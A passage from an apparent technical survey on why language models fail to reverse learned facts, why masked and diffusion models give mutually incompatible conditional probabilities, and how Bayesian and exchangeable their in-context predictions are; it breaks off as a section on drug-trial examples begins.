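In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the left-to-right objective and trained the model on each text twice, once as written and once reversed. In the reversed copy a parent's name can come before the child's, so the model gets practice at predicting the child's name from the parent's. They regard the reversed text as a second language, which the model can tell from ordinary English by its syntax.

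The unit of reversal mattered a great deal. Reversing a sentence word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the researchers also tried reversing the words but keeping names intact, and cutting the text into random-length segments and reversing only the order of the segments. They compared the methods on made-up entities of two, three or five words. The training data contained every pair forwards and half of the pairs backwards as well, and the test covered the other half.

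| Training | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Words reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Words reversed, names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros in the first row are evidence against the data being the cause. Half of the pairs had appeared in both directions, which is enough for a Bayesian learner to infer that the relation is reversible, but the model did not apply this to the rest. The 95.8% is harder to reconcile with the result of Kitouni and colleagues, who scored zero with token reversal on a version of the same task. Longer entities could explain their zero, although their example pair has only two tokens on each side.

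Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's name. The models had no earlier training on web text, so neither previously learned patterns nor brief fine-tuning can explain why they failed to recall the facts in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues reran the experiment. Given six details about a person, a model with standard training never produced the full name, while one trained with reversal that kept names intact did so 99.0% of the time. Given only the birth date, the second model still scored 0.0%. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the name coming after all the other details in a reversed biography, so that the model learns to predict it from all of them jointly. Masking at a random rate also trains the model on smaller sets of details, which may be why it did much better from the date alone, though on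 a tenth as many people.

A model trained on text reversed word by word gave the person's last name 99.3% of the time but the full name 0.0% of the time, because the last name comes first in the reversed text. When the reversal kept names intact, the model gave the full name 99.0% of the time but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. The models learned the conditional probabilities they were trained on but hardly any of the closely related ones, which an ideal predictor would have inferred.

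At larger scale the method helped, though less evenly. Pretrained models of 1.4 billion parameters had ten tries per question to name the famous child of a given parent. The best reverse-trained model succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for a model that spent the same computation on twice as much ordinary text. Fine-tuning gave bigger gains. A model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. When it had read the name first, training on random segments raised its recall of the name, given the description, from 0% to 99.0%. When it had read the description first, its recall of the description, given the name, rose from 4.0% to 70.0%. The model pretrained on random segments averaged 48.8% on nine standard benchmarks, slightly below the 49.4% of the model with equal computation.

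### Why masking carries over to the reversed question

Diffusion language models generate text by starting with every position masked and filling in the masks over several steps. They are essentially trained by masking text at a varying rate, and they reverse facts far better than autoregressive models. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) compares two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with three autoregressive models, including the recent Qwen-3.5, after fine-tuning on facts in only one direction. On parent and child pairs, the diffusion models correctly answered 44% to 54% of the reversed questions, and the autoregressive models 0.5% to 16%.

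The masking objective does not fully explain why a network can recall a fact in reverse. Hiding the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" trains the network to predict the name from a description that comes after it. In the reversed question, the description comes before the blank. The training loss never includes that order, so some property of the network must let it generalize from one order to the other.

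In a one-layer transformer this property is easy to isolate. The network fills a blank by adding up a score for each candidate answer A, and every visible token B contributes

α · Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A, and α is the attention from the blank to B. Many current models use relative positional encodings, which add information about distance to the attention computation but not to the retrieved content, so position affects α but not Y. Training on "blank is B" raises Y(A, B), which the prompt "B is blank" also uses, as long as the blank still attends to B when B comes before it.

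The paper tests this by changing only the positional encoding of a small model. On sequences of ten tokens, all versions scored at least 98% on forward recall. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned absolute positions, which mix position into the content, and 43.1% with the common rotary encoding. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a penalty or bonus for distance to the attention score. An autoregressive model of the same size scored zero in reverse. Training with the same objective on the same text can therefore leave the failure mostly in place or remove it, depending on the architecture. The paper does not address how a model learns that "son" is the inverse of "mother", which answering real questions also requires.

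### A table that is read one way

The simplest picture of a left-to-right model's knowledge is a lookup table with a row for each token the model may have just read, a column for each possible next token, and a score in each cell. Training on "Alice Bob" raises the score in Alice's row under Bob and lowers the other scores in that row. A prompt that ends in "Bob" uses Bob's row, which has not changed.

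Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse a model close to this picture. Each token x has a fixed vector, and the score for y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. If each vector is all zeros except for a single 1, in a different place for each token, Θ is exactly the table. Real token vectors overlap, so updating one cell also changes others, and this could include the reverse cell. Zhu and colleagues prove that with random vectors of high enough dimension, the change to the reverse cell is too small to help. When the training loss first falls below any chosen level, the loss on the reversed pair can still be above any constant up to log(m/2), where m is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens that is 6.2 nats, or a probability below 1 in 500 for the right answer. The theorem holds even though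 the training text contains every other pair in both orders.

The 2026 analysis of masked diffusion includes a more extreme case with two-token texts. If all the weights start at zero, left-to-right training on "Alice Bob" produces a gradient of exactly zero for every entry in Bob's row, so the probability of Alice after Bob stays at one over the size of the vocabulary however long training lasts. The failure in such a model therefore comes from the combination of architecture and objective.

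It is less clear whether this carries over to large models. Zhu and colleagues fix the number of pairs and then choose vectors with enough dimensions for it, although their experiments suggest that a dimension on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size is enough. The theorem doesn't cover a model of fixed size as the number of reversible pairs grows, which is when sharing one entry between both directions would save the most space. It also assumes fixed vectors, whereas real models learn them.

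### One concept in two roles

Learned vectors make a large difference to reverse recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which every person and every relation was a single symbol with its own learned vector. For example, "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" became three symbols, one each for Tom Smith, the relation and Mary Stone, and the model had to pick the last from the vectors of all the concepts. The facts used six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, the model saw every fact in both directions. For another, it saw only one direction, chosen at random for each fact. They then tested the model on the directions it had not seen.

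These models did learn to reverse. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 when it is the second, and so on, and averages these values. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 for models of 1 to 18 layers, and tended to be higher with more entities in the first group. Each score is the model's best on the test facts at any point in a run of three million steps, so the scores somewhat overstate performance. They are still high enough to refute the claim that left-to-right prediction by itself makes reversal impossible.

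Wang and Sun therefore look for the cause in the step from names to concepts, and they propose two mechanisms. In the first, a model represents an entity separately as a subject and as an answer. When it reads "Tom Smith" as the subject of a sentence, its lower layers combine the tokens into a representation of the person. When it is about to write the name as an answer, the representation forms in its upper layers. Learning that Tom's wife is Mary strengthens a link from the lower-layer Tom to the upper-layer Mary. The question about Mary's husband starts from the lower-layer Mary and needs the upper-layer Tom. Unless the two representations of each person are connected, the learned link doesn't help. Cognitive scientists call the general difficulty of joining scattered information into one concept the binding problem.

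Their other mechanism is interference between names. A model does not store a representation of a person as a separate object that it can edit. It recomputes the representation from the name each time, using weights that all names share. Suppose that two people, a and b, appear in one training step, and that their names activate the hidden units of a layer with strengths α and β. Gradient descent with step size η then changes the representation of a by

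Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) · ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that would lower the loss L for a. The other term is b's correction, scaled by the overlap between the two names' activations. If the overlap α · β is half of ‖α‖², the change to a weights b's gradient half as heavily as a's own. Updates for people with similar names would then distort each other's facts, and the distortion would build up from layer to layer.

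To test the ideas together, Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and trained a model to predict the representation of the answer, whereas a standard model predicts the tokens of the answer's name. This model could reverse facts, but its performance fell consistently as more entities shared a first or last name, and fell further in deeper networks, as the interference account implies. The design requires knowing where concept representations are in the text, which ordinary pretraining text does not mark. The results favour the architecture as the cause, particularly the way a transformer builds concepts from names, but finite training may also contribute, since scores generally improved with more entities.

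### Changing what the model reads

Training a left-to-right model on more facts in both directions does not reliably help it reverse other facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, 19,800 of them in both directions. It answered almost none of the reversed questions about the other 200. This result is in tension with Wang and Sun's, because their models also learned from a mixture of two-way and one-way facts. Wang and Sun used more entities, and Coda-Forno and colleagues surrounded each fact with random extra tokens, but it is not clear which difference matters.

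Lampinen and colleagues found a gap between facts in the prompt and facts learned by fine-tuning. Missing information can't be the cause, because the facts were the same in both cases. The cause could still be the objective or the architecture, since learning in weights differs from learning in context in both respects.

Adding the reversed statements to the training text helps, but it gives the model the answer, and it may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried a subtler addition, the identity bridge, which is a statement that links an entity to itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, on 100 random pairings of real first names as husband and wife. The recipe for one couple was as follows.

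| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | Training, six copies |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | Training, one copy |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | Training, one copy |
| The wife of Bob is? | Alice | Test only |

With the forward facts alone, the model stayed near 0% on the reversed questions. With the recipe it reached about 50%, and a version with parents and children gave a similar result. A reader who understands marriage learns nothing about who is married to whom from the two added statements, so the ideal predictor would give the same answers without them. They must work by changing which solution gradient descent finds.

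Ma and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model in which gradient descent favours weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For example, take a two-by-two table of scores for Alice and Bob, where the rows are the name in the question and the columns are the name in the answer. Suppose that training on the forward fact requires a score of 1 for Alice to Bob, and let x be the score for the reverse, Bob to Alice. If the two identity cells are zero, the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model doesn't learn the reverse. If the identity statements require 1 in the cells for Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob, the norm is √5 ≈ 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The table with the smallest norm then contains the reverse fact, although no training example stated it. The full proof also assumes that the model already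 represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband".

The experiments only partly fit the theory. In the one-layer model, the plain statement "the name of Alice is Alice" should work as well as the longer one about her husband's wife, but in Llama it did not work at all. Reverse accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names (here, numbers), about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to copy, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. This tendency dropped early in training, then slowly returned. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, and ranged from 12% to 55% across the values tried. The main experiments used the value with the best test score, so about 50% is probably optimistic for a new set of names.

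The result still weakens the view that an autoregressive model can reverse a fact only after training on the reverse, but how much depends on how one reads the second line of the recipe. If the model treats "Alice's husband" as another way to refer to Bob, that line is the reversed fact with a description in place of Bob's name, and the test only requires the model to replace the description with the name.

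### Two entries for one fact

The remedies might work because the model stores a fact once, in a form it can recall from either end, or because it stores the fact twice. To investigate this, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared masked language modelling with a method that keeps the autoregressive model. In the second method, each training example contains the fact with part of it hidden, followed by the complete fact, which the model is trained to predict. When the hidden part is the first entity, the model has to recover it from the second.

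The experiments used pretrained models, BERT-Large for masking and Gemma-3 4B for the autoregressive method, except on the 20,000 simple facts, where the models were trained from scratch. Some of the test facts had appeared in only one direction during training. The table gives accuracy when these facts were tested in reverse. Left-to-right training scored near zero in every case.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Autoregressive with hidden copies | With the first entity never hidden |
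|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 simple facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last column, the researchers again hid the relation and the second entity during training but always left the first entity visible, and reverse recall vanished. If a model stored each fact as one piece of knowledge, learning it so thoroughly in the forward direction should have produced at least some reverse recall. The masked model may have scored zero because it never had to predict the first entity's name. That explanation is weaker for the autoregressive model, which did have to write the first entity in the complete version, though it could do so by copying.

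Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' hidden states for a fact and its reverse at the point where the model predicts the missing entity. The states should be close together if the two directions share one representation, but they were far apart, and in the masked model the reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact. A fixed transformation could still have connected the two directions, much as the vector difference between "king" and "man" resembles that between "queen" and "woman". To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the differences between pairs of hidden states to distinguish reversals from other pairs of facts. It could not separate reversals from pairs of unrelated facts in the autoregressive model, and in the masked model it mostly confused them with pairs that shared a first entity.

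The researchers conclude that the results of both methods are consistent with models storing the forward and reverse directions of a fact as separate entries. The evidence from hidden states is the weaker of the two. The tests detect only linear structure, as the researchers acknowledge, so they could have missed a nonlinear rule for reversal. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which model groups facts more strongly by their first entity.

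The ideal predictor sets a standard for a model's probabilities, not for how a network stores them, so storing a fact twice would not be a fault if learning one entry also updated the other. The last column of the table is evidence that this update does not happen. This suggests that a high reverse score after masking or reverse training means that the model was trained to predict the first entity from the second. The score is little evidence of whether the model would reverse a fact without being trained on that prediction, though Wang and Sun's models did reverse such facts when they were about single symbols.

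## Conditional probabilities that fit no single joint distribution

If a network stores the two directions of a fact as separate entries, the probability of the name given the description does not constrain the probability of the description given the name. This breaks no probability axiom in an autoregressive model, but some other models give several probabilities for the same event, and these can contradict each other. Statisticians have long tested for such contradictions by checking whether two sets of conditional probabilities could come from one joint distribution.

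### The compatibility condition

Suppose that x and y can each be 0 or 1, and that a model supplies one table for p(x | y) and another for p(y | x). The tables are compatible if some joint distribution p(x, y) has both of them as its conditionals. By the chain rule, p(x | y) · p(y) = p(y | x) · p(x), so wherever the probabilities are positive,

p(x | y) / p(y | x) = p(x) / p(y)

The ratio on the left must therefore split into a factor that depends only on x and a factor that depends only on y. With two values each, this comes down to a single number, the odds ratio. It is the odds of x = 1 when y = 1, divided by the odds of x = 1 when y = 0. In terms of the joint distribution it equals

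p(1, 1) · p(0, 0) / (p(1, 0) · p(0, 1))

Exchanging x and y leaves this expression unchanged, so both tables must give the same odds ratio. The two tables below do not.

| Conditional | Condition is 1 | Condition is 0 | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 given y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 and 1/4 | 16 |
| y = 1 given x | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 and 2/3 | 6 |

Each row is a valid set of probabilities, but no joint distribution matches both. The contradiction appears if we generate pairs by alternately redrawing x given y and y given x. In the long run, x is 1 in 58% of draws and y is 1 in 63%, but the pair (1, 1) occurs 51% of the time just after a redraw of x and 46% of the time just after a redraw of y.

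Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, count free parameters to explain why some models can have this problem and others cannot. A joint distribution over two binary items has three free numbers. An autoregressive model supplies exactly three, one for p(x) and two for p(y | x). The two tables above contain four, so they fit a joint distribution only if they satisfy one equation, the equality of the odds ratios. For a text of L tokens, a model that predicts any single token from all the others supplies roughly L times as many numbers as a joint distribution has. The excess makes contradictions possible, but their size has to be measured.

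### Masked models

Masked language models learn many conditional distributions at once. Their training loss is lowest when every conditional matches the data, which would make the conditionals consistent with each other, but no term in the loss compares one conditional with another.

Young and colleagues measured this inconsistency in RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. For example, "Brown cats" in a sentence that begins "Brown cats are the most common type of pets" could be replaced by "Brown dogs", "White cats" or "White dogs". The equality of odds ratios relates eight conditional probabilities for these four pairs, such as that of "cats" after "Brown" or of "White" before "dogs". The researchers solved the equation for one of the eight, using the model's values for the other seven, and compared the solution with the model's own value. Over 7,431 such sets from web text, the natural logarithms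 of the two differed on average by 0.836 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.792 for the larger, a factor of more than two. In some cases the solved "probability" was larger than 1. Each of the eight probabilities enters the equation as a single factor, so these figures are also the average gap between the two log odds ratios. The gap in the table above is log(16/6) = 0.98, only slightly larger than RoBERTa's.

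Young and colleagues admit that they built the sets in a somewhat unprincipled way, but a later test gave similar numbers. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) reports average gaps of 0.64 to 0.80 for five masked models, each tested on 300 sets. Its control is GPT-2, whose gap must be zero because it is autoregressive.

Contradictions of this size also affect answers. Young and colleagues tested this on T5 and UL2, masked models that can fill a blank with several tokens. The usual way to ask such a model a question is to put a blank after it. One can also hide the question's last three words and supply them as the beginning of the model's reply. The model receives the same words either way, so its probabilities for the answer should not change. But on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the 20-billion-parameter UL2 gave different answers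 to two such versions of a question 14% of the time on average. The researchers had chosen the versions by their accuracy on separate validation questions, so bad formats do not explain the disagreement.

They then combined up to ten versions of each question by choosing the answer with the highest probability in any version, which did better in pilot experiments than averaging the probabilities. Accuracy tended to rise as they combined more versions. An ideal predictor would not improve, since it would give the same distribution for all ten versions. The gain suggests that the model's errors vary with the position of the mask, so that one version can make up for errors in another. Combining versions does not remove the contradictions, and Young and colleagues call it a limited patch.

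### Diffusion models and the order of revealing

The same problem affects diffusion language models, which can reveal the tokens of a text in any order. Multiplying the conditionals in any fixed order gives a valid distribution over texts, but different orders can give different distributions. *DUEL* (2026) therefore describes such a model as a family of distributions, one for each rule about which tokens to reveal next. If the conditionals were compatible, these distributions would all be the same.

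Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, measured how much the joint distributions produced by different orders differ in LLaDA-2.1-mini. He gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 web passages and scored the next 128, changing only the order in which the model revealed them. Revealing from left to right gave an average log-probability of −3.00 nats per token, and the worst of six orders gave −3.49. Over 128 tokens the difference is about 63 nats, so the probability the model gives the same text differs by a factor of about 10²⁷ between these two orders.

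The worst order was built from the correct text by always revealing the token to which the model gave the lowest probability, which nobody would do when generating. But the experiment left out the most disruptive rearrangements, because the model works through a text in blocks of 32 tokens and the orders differed only within blocks. A compatible model would have given the same total for every order, including this extreme one.

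Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, breaks such gaps into small pieces. Let a and b be tokens for two hidden positions, and q the model's probabilities given everything revealed so far. Revealing a and then b, instead of b and then a, changes the log-probability by

C = log q(a) + log q(b | a) − log q(b) − log q(a | b)

C is zero for every pair if the conditionals are compatible. If we draw the pair in the order a, b, the average of C is the KL divergence between the distributions that the two orders produce. The gap between any two orders of a longer text is a sum of C values, one for each swap of neighbours needed to turn one order into the other. Reversing a block of 32 tokens takes 496 swaps, so small contradictions can add up, though they can also cancel. *CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing models in this way, gives an extreme toy example in which one order assigns two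 words a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the other 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

These gaps come from defects in the model, but they are easy to mistake for properties of the text. In *Reversing the text is not reversing the path*, Taguchi (2026) examines the idea that a text with a causal order might be measurably irreversible, in the sense physicists use for processes that cannot run backwards. For a masked model, one candidate measure is the difference between the left-to-right and right-to-left log-probabilities of the same text. If the model's conditionals share a joint distribution, this difference is zero for every text, so any other value reflects a defect in the model. When Taguchi scored identical texts with two masked models, they gave opposite results.

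An ideal predictor of human text would show none of these contradictions, even when the writers contradict one another. It has a single joint distribution over texts, the mixture of all the sources, and computes every prediction for a hidden token as a ratio of sums of probabilities from that mixture. This holds as long as the choice of which tokens to hide carries no information about the text. Similarly, Kim proves that C is always zero for a diffusion model that matches the data for every mask. *CONTESTS* gives the example of a masked model that counts word sequences of a fixed length and predicts the hidden word from the counts. This model cannot contradict itself, because all its conditionals come from the same counts.

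The data are therefore not the cause. Kim says the likely causes are limited capacity, masks that training rarely covers and imperfect optimisation, and notes that his theory still lacks broad empirical support. *PIG* (2026), which proposes a faster way of generating text with diffusion models, also attributes the differences to finite capacity, because training averages over all orders and a limited network cannot fit every order exactly. If finite capacity is the cause, the contradictions should shrink as models grow, but what little evidence exists suggests that they shrink slowly. The larger RoBERTa has nearly three times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its average gap is only 5% lower.

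### One string, several tokenizations

Autoregressive models avoid these contradictions, but only for sequences of tokens. People usually want the probability of a string of characters, and one string can correspond to many token sequences. With the vocabulary {a, ab, b, c, ca, cab}, a model can write "cab" in four ways: as one token, as c + ab, as ca + b, or as c + a + b. The probability of the string S is the sum over all its tokenizations T,

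P(S) = Σ P(T)

The number of terms in the sum grows exponentially with the string's length, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, so exact computation is infeasible in practice for long strings. Researchers nearly always report only one term, the probability of the tokenizer's default tokenization, which understates the probability of the string.

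Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the missing part by importance sampling. They drew 30 tokenizations of each text from a distribution Q that was easy to sample, and averaged P(T)/Q(T). This average equals the full sum in expectation if Q gives every possible tokenization some chance, and it is more precise when Q is close to the relative probabilities the model gives the tokenizations. So they built Q word by word from the model's probabilities. On short phrases, where they could add up the probabilities of every tokenization, the estimates were close to the true sums.

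Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Counting all tokenizations usually improved the log loss by less than 0.5%. For GPT-2 the gain was 0.45% on Wikipedia, 1.56% on Twitter posts and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM it ranged from 0.10% on French to 1.31% on Basque and 1.32% on Twitter posts. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) had earlier argued for computing the full sum, though according to Chirkova and colleagues, its experiments also found negligible differences on familiar kinds of text and differences of 0.9% to 1.9% on unfamiliar ones.

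Percentages of the log loss make the gap look smaller than it is. GPT-2's gain on Wikipedia is 0.005 bits per character, or 5 bits over 1,000 characters, so the full probability of a 1,000-character passage is about 32 times that of its default tokenization. For the speeches, the factor is over a million. The gap matters little for comparing models by average loss, but it matters more when someone treats the default tokenization's probability as the probability of a particular text.

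Rare words account for much of the gap. The default tokenization had a probability above 0.999 for 90% of the words and word pieces that Chirkova and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia. It fell below one half for 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic". Common words are one or two tokens long and appear in that form many times in the training data, while rare words are split into more tokens and appear less often, so the model gets little training in choosing their standard tokenization.

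An ideal predictor trained on the same token sequences would have no gap. The usual tokenizers split a given text in only one way, so the predictor would give the other tokenizations no probability, and the default term would be the whole sum. The gap measures the probability that the model assigns to sequences its training never contained, which looks like a result of insufficient training. The error arises when a researcher treats one term as the total. Unlike the masked models, GPT-2 does not contradict itself here.

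### Belief updates and the model's own likelihoods

Bayes' rule ties together conditionals that run in opposite directions, so it offers a way to look for incompatibility in what an autoregressive model has learned about the world. For two hypotheses or classes c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, the rule says that

log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

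The left side is the change in the log-odds between the classes once the evidence is in, and the right side is the log likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, read all the probabilities from the same model. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC, is the correlation between the two sides over many classes and pieces of evidence:

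BCC = Corr(log likelihood ratio, change in log-odds)

If we write the equation for each of two pieces of evidence and subtract one equation from the other, the prior cancels, leaving an equality between two odds ratios. The coefficient therefore loosely tests the compatibility condition.

In one of the paper's examples, a conversation about literature continues with "My favourite author is", and the classes are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The probabilities here are made up for illustration. Suppose the model gives Austen 0.02 and Shakespeare 0.04 without the evidence, so the log-odds for Austen are log 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose also that "social observers" is three times as likely after the Austen sentence as after the Shakespeare sentence. The evidence should then raise the log-odds by log 3 = 1.10. If the model gives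 Austen 0.026 and Shakespeare 0.030 when the evidence comes first, the log-odds are −0.14, a rise of 0.55, which is half of what the model's own likelihoods require.

The researchers had GPT-4o write evidence and conversations for ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons per model. They tested base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, from five families. The table shows a small and a large model from each family. The slope is for a line fitted to the observed changes against the expected ones, and the last column gives the share of cases in which the two changes had the same sign.

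| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
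| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). In Pythia models saved at many points during training, it also tended to rise as training went on, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A correlation ignores scale. If every update were half as large as it should be, as in the Austen example, the coefficient would still be 1. A coherent model would have a slope of 1, but every slope in the table is below one half. Part of the shortfall is noise, because a least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. For the larger Llama model, that ratio is 0.457 / 0.739, or about 0.62, so its updates would be too small even without the noise. Imran and colleagues do not know why, though they find that the slope is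 lower when the evidence text is less probable.

Imran and colleagues chose a correlation over the more obvious measure, the average squared difference between the two sides of the equation, because a model that gives every token the same probability would get a perfect score on that measure. Both sides would always be zero. Reporting the slope with the correlation, as the paper does, avoids this problem and also reveals differences in scale, which a correlation alone misses. The choice of measure may also explain why an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which used an error measure, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency. That study attributed the result to the reversal curse, but Imran and colleagues reply that the curse should then have disrupted their own trend too.

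An ideal predictor of human text could score below 1 on this test, though not on the test for masked models. The likelihoods come from texts that name the author first, and the updates come from texts by different writers that state the preference first. Someone who has just named Jane Austen may not bother to add that they like social observers, while someone who opens with that preference may be leading up to a less obvious name. An ideal predictor would follow both habits, and the equation need not hold between them. A coefficient of 0.74 is therefore not by itself evidence of a defect, and the ideal score is unknown. But such habits less easily explain why the updates would shrink by half or more on average across ten unrelated categories.

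The coefficient is easier to interpret when the right answer is known independently of the model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) adapted it to games with hidden information, played by Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model's opponent is one of two types, each of which chooses between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. If the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A should raise the log-odds of the first type by log 2 = 0.69. The researchers used these true likelihoods in place of the model's own. They estimated the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the opponent's type from the network's hidden states.

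The beliefs read from the hidden states were close to Bayesian at first but became less so. Their coefficient fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the simple game, and by the third turn of a poker game and a word-guessing game. For Llama in the simple game, the slope started at about 1 and later fell below 1, so the model began to underreact to new moves. Errors in the probes could explain some of the decline, but the coefficient for the model's stated answers also fell.

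When the opponent's true strategies are the reference, a low coefficient means that the model has departed from the correct posterior, even if its own probabilities agree with one another. Differences between writers cannot explain this departure. An ideal predictor of human play might well predict the moves of a player who has lost track of the game, but it would still update its weights on the opponent's possible types by Bayes' rule as accurately in round 10 as in round 2.

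## Predictions that depend on the order of examples in the prompt

If examples are independent draws from one source, whether they are coin tosses, patient records or worked examples in a prompt, their order does not affect a Bayesian's prediction. For instance, a Bayesian predicting the next move of an opponent of fixed type needs to know how often the opponent made each move, but not in what order. A language model, however, reads the examples from left to right, and shuffling them often changes its prediction. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

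### Exchangeable data and the martingale property

Tosses of a coin with unknown bias are exchangeable, since three heads followed by a tail is exactly as probable as a tail followed by three heads. They are not independent for the person predicting them, because each head makes the next head more likely. By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities of an endless exchangeable sequence have, under mild conditions, the form

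P(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here θ is an unknown parameter of the source, such as the coin's bias, and π is a prior over it. Any predictor with exchangeable probabilities therefore behaves like a Bayesian with some prior, even if it wasn't designed with one. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) adds that the predictor's distribution converges to the source's as the data accumulate.

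Exchangeability is hard to test directly because a long list has too many orders, which is why researchers test the martingale property instead. In symbols, it requires that

P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k

Suppose that a coin has given three heads and one tail, and that the prior is uniform over its bias. The probability of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two, which is 4/6 = 2/3. Now imagine one more toss before predicting. It lands heads with probability 4/6, which would raise the prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 2/6, which would lower it to 4/7. The average is

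(4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 28/42 = 2/3

*One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) gives a short proof of the general case. The prediction for any future toss is the average bias given the data, and an imagined toss adds no data.

In any autoregressive model, the probability of heads on the sixth toss is by definition the average of the model's predictions for that toss over possible fifth tosses. The martingale property also requires this average to equal the predicted probability of heads on the fifth toss. This requirement is not an axiom of probability, and it is reasonable only if the two tosses are interchangeable.

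*Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that passing the test does not establish exchangeability. For example, suppose a predictor gives older tosses less weight. It starts with a count of 1 for heads and 1 for tails, multiplies both counts by 0.88 before adding each new toss, and predicts heads in proportion to the heads count. It is not exchangeable, since it gives heads a probability of 0.65 after H H H T and 0.72 after T H H H. But it has the martingale property. If N is the total count and p is the current probability of heads, the next prediction is (0.88Np + 1) / (0.88N + 1) after a head and 0.88Np / (0.88N + 1) after a tail. The average of these, weighted by p and 1 − p, is p.

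### Coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues motivate their tests with the example of a drug trial. A company has outcomes for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate outcomes for the other 50, many times, to decide whether to finish the trial. If the model's predictions drift as it generates outcomes, the decision depends on how many it has generated.

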